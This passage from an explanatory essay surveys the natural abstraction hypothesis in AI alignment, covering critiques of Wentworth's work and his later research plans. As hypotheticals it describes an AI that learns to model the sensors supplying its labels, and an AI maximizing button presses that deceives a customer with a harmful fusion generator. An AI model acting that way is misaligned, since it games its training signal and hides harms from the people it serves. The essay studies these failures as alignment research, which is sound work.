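The next step in Wentworth's argument is less likely to succeed. Developers train the predictive system further on an imperfect record of what people want, hoping it will use its existing concept of human values to fit the record. For this to work, the record has to be good enough to make that concept useful, but so noisy that the system can't do better by modelling how people produced the record. Wentworth noted that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He put the chance of this step succeeding at 10–20%, and the chance of the whole path succeeding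 in the short term at about 10%.

In the reservoir example, suppose developers use 1,000 sensor readings as labels for clean water. If the AI treats each label as the state of the water plus a random error, it needs about 81 bits to record the errors. An AI that favours the shortest total description will model the sensors instead if the errors follow a pattern it can describe in fewer than 81 bits. With a million labels, that limit rises to about 81,000 bits, so more data of the same quality makes the AI more likely to learn the wrong concept.

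Charlie Steiner objects that there may be too many natural concepts. People describe one another in several vocabularies, and more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". If one of them is natural, the others probably are too, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then narrow the choice, but people would still have to specify carefully which concept they meant.

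*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some concepts are more natural than others. It proposes targeting a minimal model of what different concepts of human values have in common, and its author thinks optimizing this model would not threaten humanity's survival. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, since the values people would want an AI to optimize are no longer the natural concept.

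The commenter seems right to worry. One account of a good life is based on pleasure, another on getting what one wants, and a third on achievement. They agree about most ordinary lives, so a model of what they share would be useful for prediction. But they disagree about life on a drug that provides constant pleasure and removes every ambition, and what they share doesn't settle that case. Strong optimization tends to produce unusual cases, where such disagreements matter most.

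Steiner also worried that AI systems may learn too few natural concepts. According to *Take 5*, a network that has found one way to solve a problem gains nothing from finding another, so it may never learn the concept people use. One reader of Wentworth's work expected "tree" to depend mostly on trees but "justice" to depend on human social instincts, which have a long and accidental history. *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further, attributing shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the minds that share them.

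In the review that criticized Wentworth's reliance on infinite limits, Soares also doubted that natural abstractions would yield a workable account of human values. He expects that any definition loose enough to include the concept of a window will include a great many others, so which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its design, training and objectives. His doubt applies more to some goals than to others. An AI's design is unlikely to change what counts as the energy of a gas, but it could easily change which of several similar concepts of fairness the AI uses.

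*Natural Abstractions* summarizes a different criticism from Steve Byrnes, who thinks this research does not focus on the most important bottlenecks in alignment. One plausible bottleneck is motivation. A reader of *The Pointers Problem* argued that an advanced AI will understand what people mean by ordinary English. If so, ordinary English would be enough to identify the right concept, but people would still have to make the AI care about it.

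Wentworth agreed that understanding is not enough. If developers train an AI to maximize presses of a button, and a customer promises to press it in return for a fusion generator, the AI may understand exactly what the customer wants but still deliver a generator with side effects that the customer will notice only after pressing the button. Another reader questioned whether the AI would reliably understand the request, because its concept of a fusion generator might leave out safety features that the customer takes for granted.

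These replies separate finding a concept inside an AI from making the AI pursue it, two tasks that "alignment by default" combines. Progress on natural latents could help people with the first task and would make the motivation problem easier to state, but would not by itself solve that problem.

### Values that concern what happens inside

One critic argues that alignment would be harder if Wentworth's theory were true. If minds recognize things by their effects at a distance, an AI that learns to value diamonds may really value whatever is hard, shiny and dense. It would then fill the world with an easier-to-make material with those properties. Similarly, an AI that values happy people might create simple programs that talk and act like happy people but experience nothing.

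Wentworth replied that the inside of a thing can also be relevant far away. For example, a tree's DNA is relevant to other trees with the same ancestors. A commenter added that a material that behaved exactly like diamond in every interaction would be diamond for all practical purposes.

These answers work well for diamonds. A substitute that only looks like a diamond from across the room will fail some test, such as one of how it burns or conducts heat, and the concept can include those tests. Experience is harder, because people may care about it even when it has almost no outward effect.

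Suppose a patient is equally likely to be in pain or not, and hides it so well that an observer guesses correctly 51% of the time instead of 50%. The patient's behaviour carries about 0.0003 bits of information about the pain. A summary with a tolerance of 0.01 bits would leave out the pain, although it may be the most important fact about the situation. Relevance at a distance measures how much a fact affects other things, but people value some facts for their own sake.

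A defender of natural latents could choose different parts. Pain may affect many regions of the brain at once and persist for hours, so information about it could be redundant across those regions or moments even if the pain never shows on the patient's face. Because human brains resemble one another, what scientists learn about pain in one person also applies to others.

This defence is weaker for minds unlike ours. Similarity between brains can support a judgement about another human, but it helps little in judging a program that only produces the same words. Someone who wants an AI to care about experience must decide which inner processes count as experience, and the outward evidence may fit several answers.

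### Wentworth's latest plan

Wentworth still treats natural abstraction as the main obstacle. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes the route he hopes for, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps it. Researchers would first understand abstraction and agency well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably. They would then look among those concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's internal search process towards it. He calls this a median plan among many, and says he works on natural abstraction because most of the others depend on it too.

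The update describes natural latents as a major foothold, but says the main focus has shifted to finding the next one. The theory identifies which information a summary should contain, but gives much less guidance on the summary's form, the laws that connect summaries of different things, or how to fill in realistic details from a summary.

The last of these gaps matters for goals because an AI that receives a goal as a summary has to choose the details that realize it. A theory of which details are typical would help exclude strange choices, such as a filter around each probe.

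Even less is known about how a network represents the structure of the world it learns from. Wentworth hopes to find general laws for how networks do this by comparing different ones. If advanced AI arrives soon, he expects to delegate some of the work to AI systems, but he thinks human understanding will still limit the research, because people must be able to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

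One commenter on the update argued that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans but less so for AIs, and that the way people revise their values as they learn depends on how human minds work. An AI with a different design might therefore start with the right concept and extend it wrongly. The commenter suggested that the target would have to be indirect, something like what people would want after much more thought, and doubted that an AI would form such a concept unless people taught it.

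Another commenter pointed out that networks learn through many small improvements, so a network may never find a concept that becomes useful only once a thousand pieces are in place, even if that concept would predict the world very well. A third observed that nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because there are too many interactions for a person to follow. This suggests that some human summaries are simple because human minds are limited, and that an AI with a larger capacity might not share them.

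Wentworth has also considered what would follow if natural abstraction failed. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and assumes an extreme version of this failure. A faithful translation of a human concept might then be too long to fit inside the AI, which would make it impossible to give the AI the full range of human values.

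A less ambitious goal may need less translation. Some readers of Wentworth's work hope that natural concepts will suffice for limited tasks, such as placing a strawberry on a plate without damaging anything else and then shutting down. Such a task requires a usable concept of a side effect but not a complete theory of human values. It also requires less optimization, so the AI has less reason to search for unusual cases where its concepts and ours diverge.

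*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations need not use human concepts. They only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually receives, where a dangerous input is one that gives it an opportunity to act against people's wishes. This is a weaker requirement than a faithful translation of human values. But developers would need to know which dangerous inputs the AI will receive, and a test that samples ordinary inputs may include none of them.
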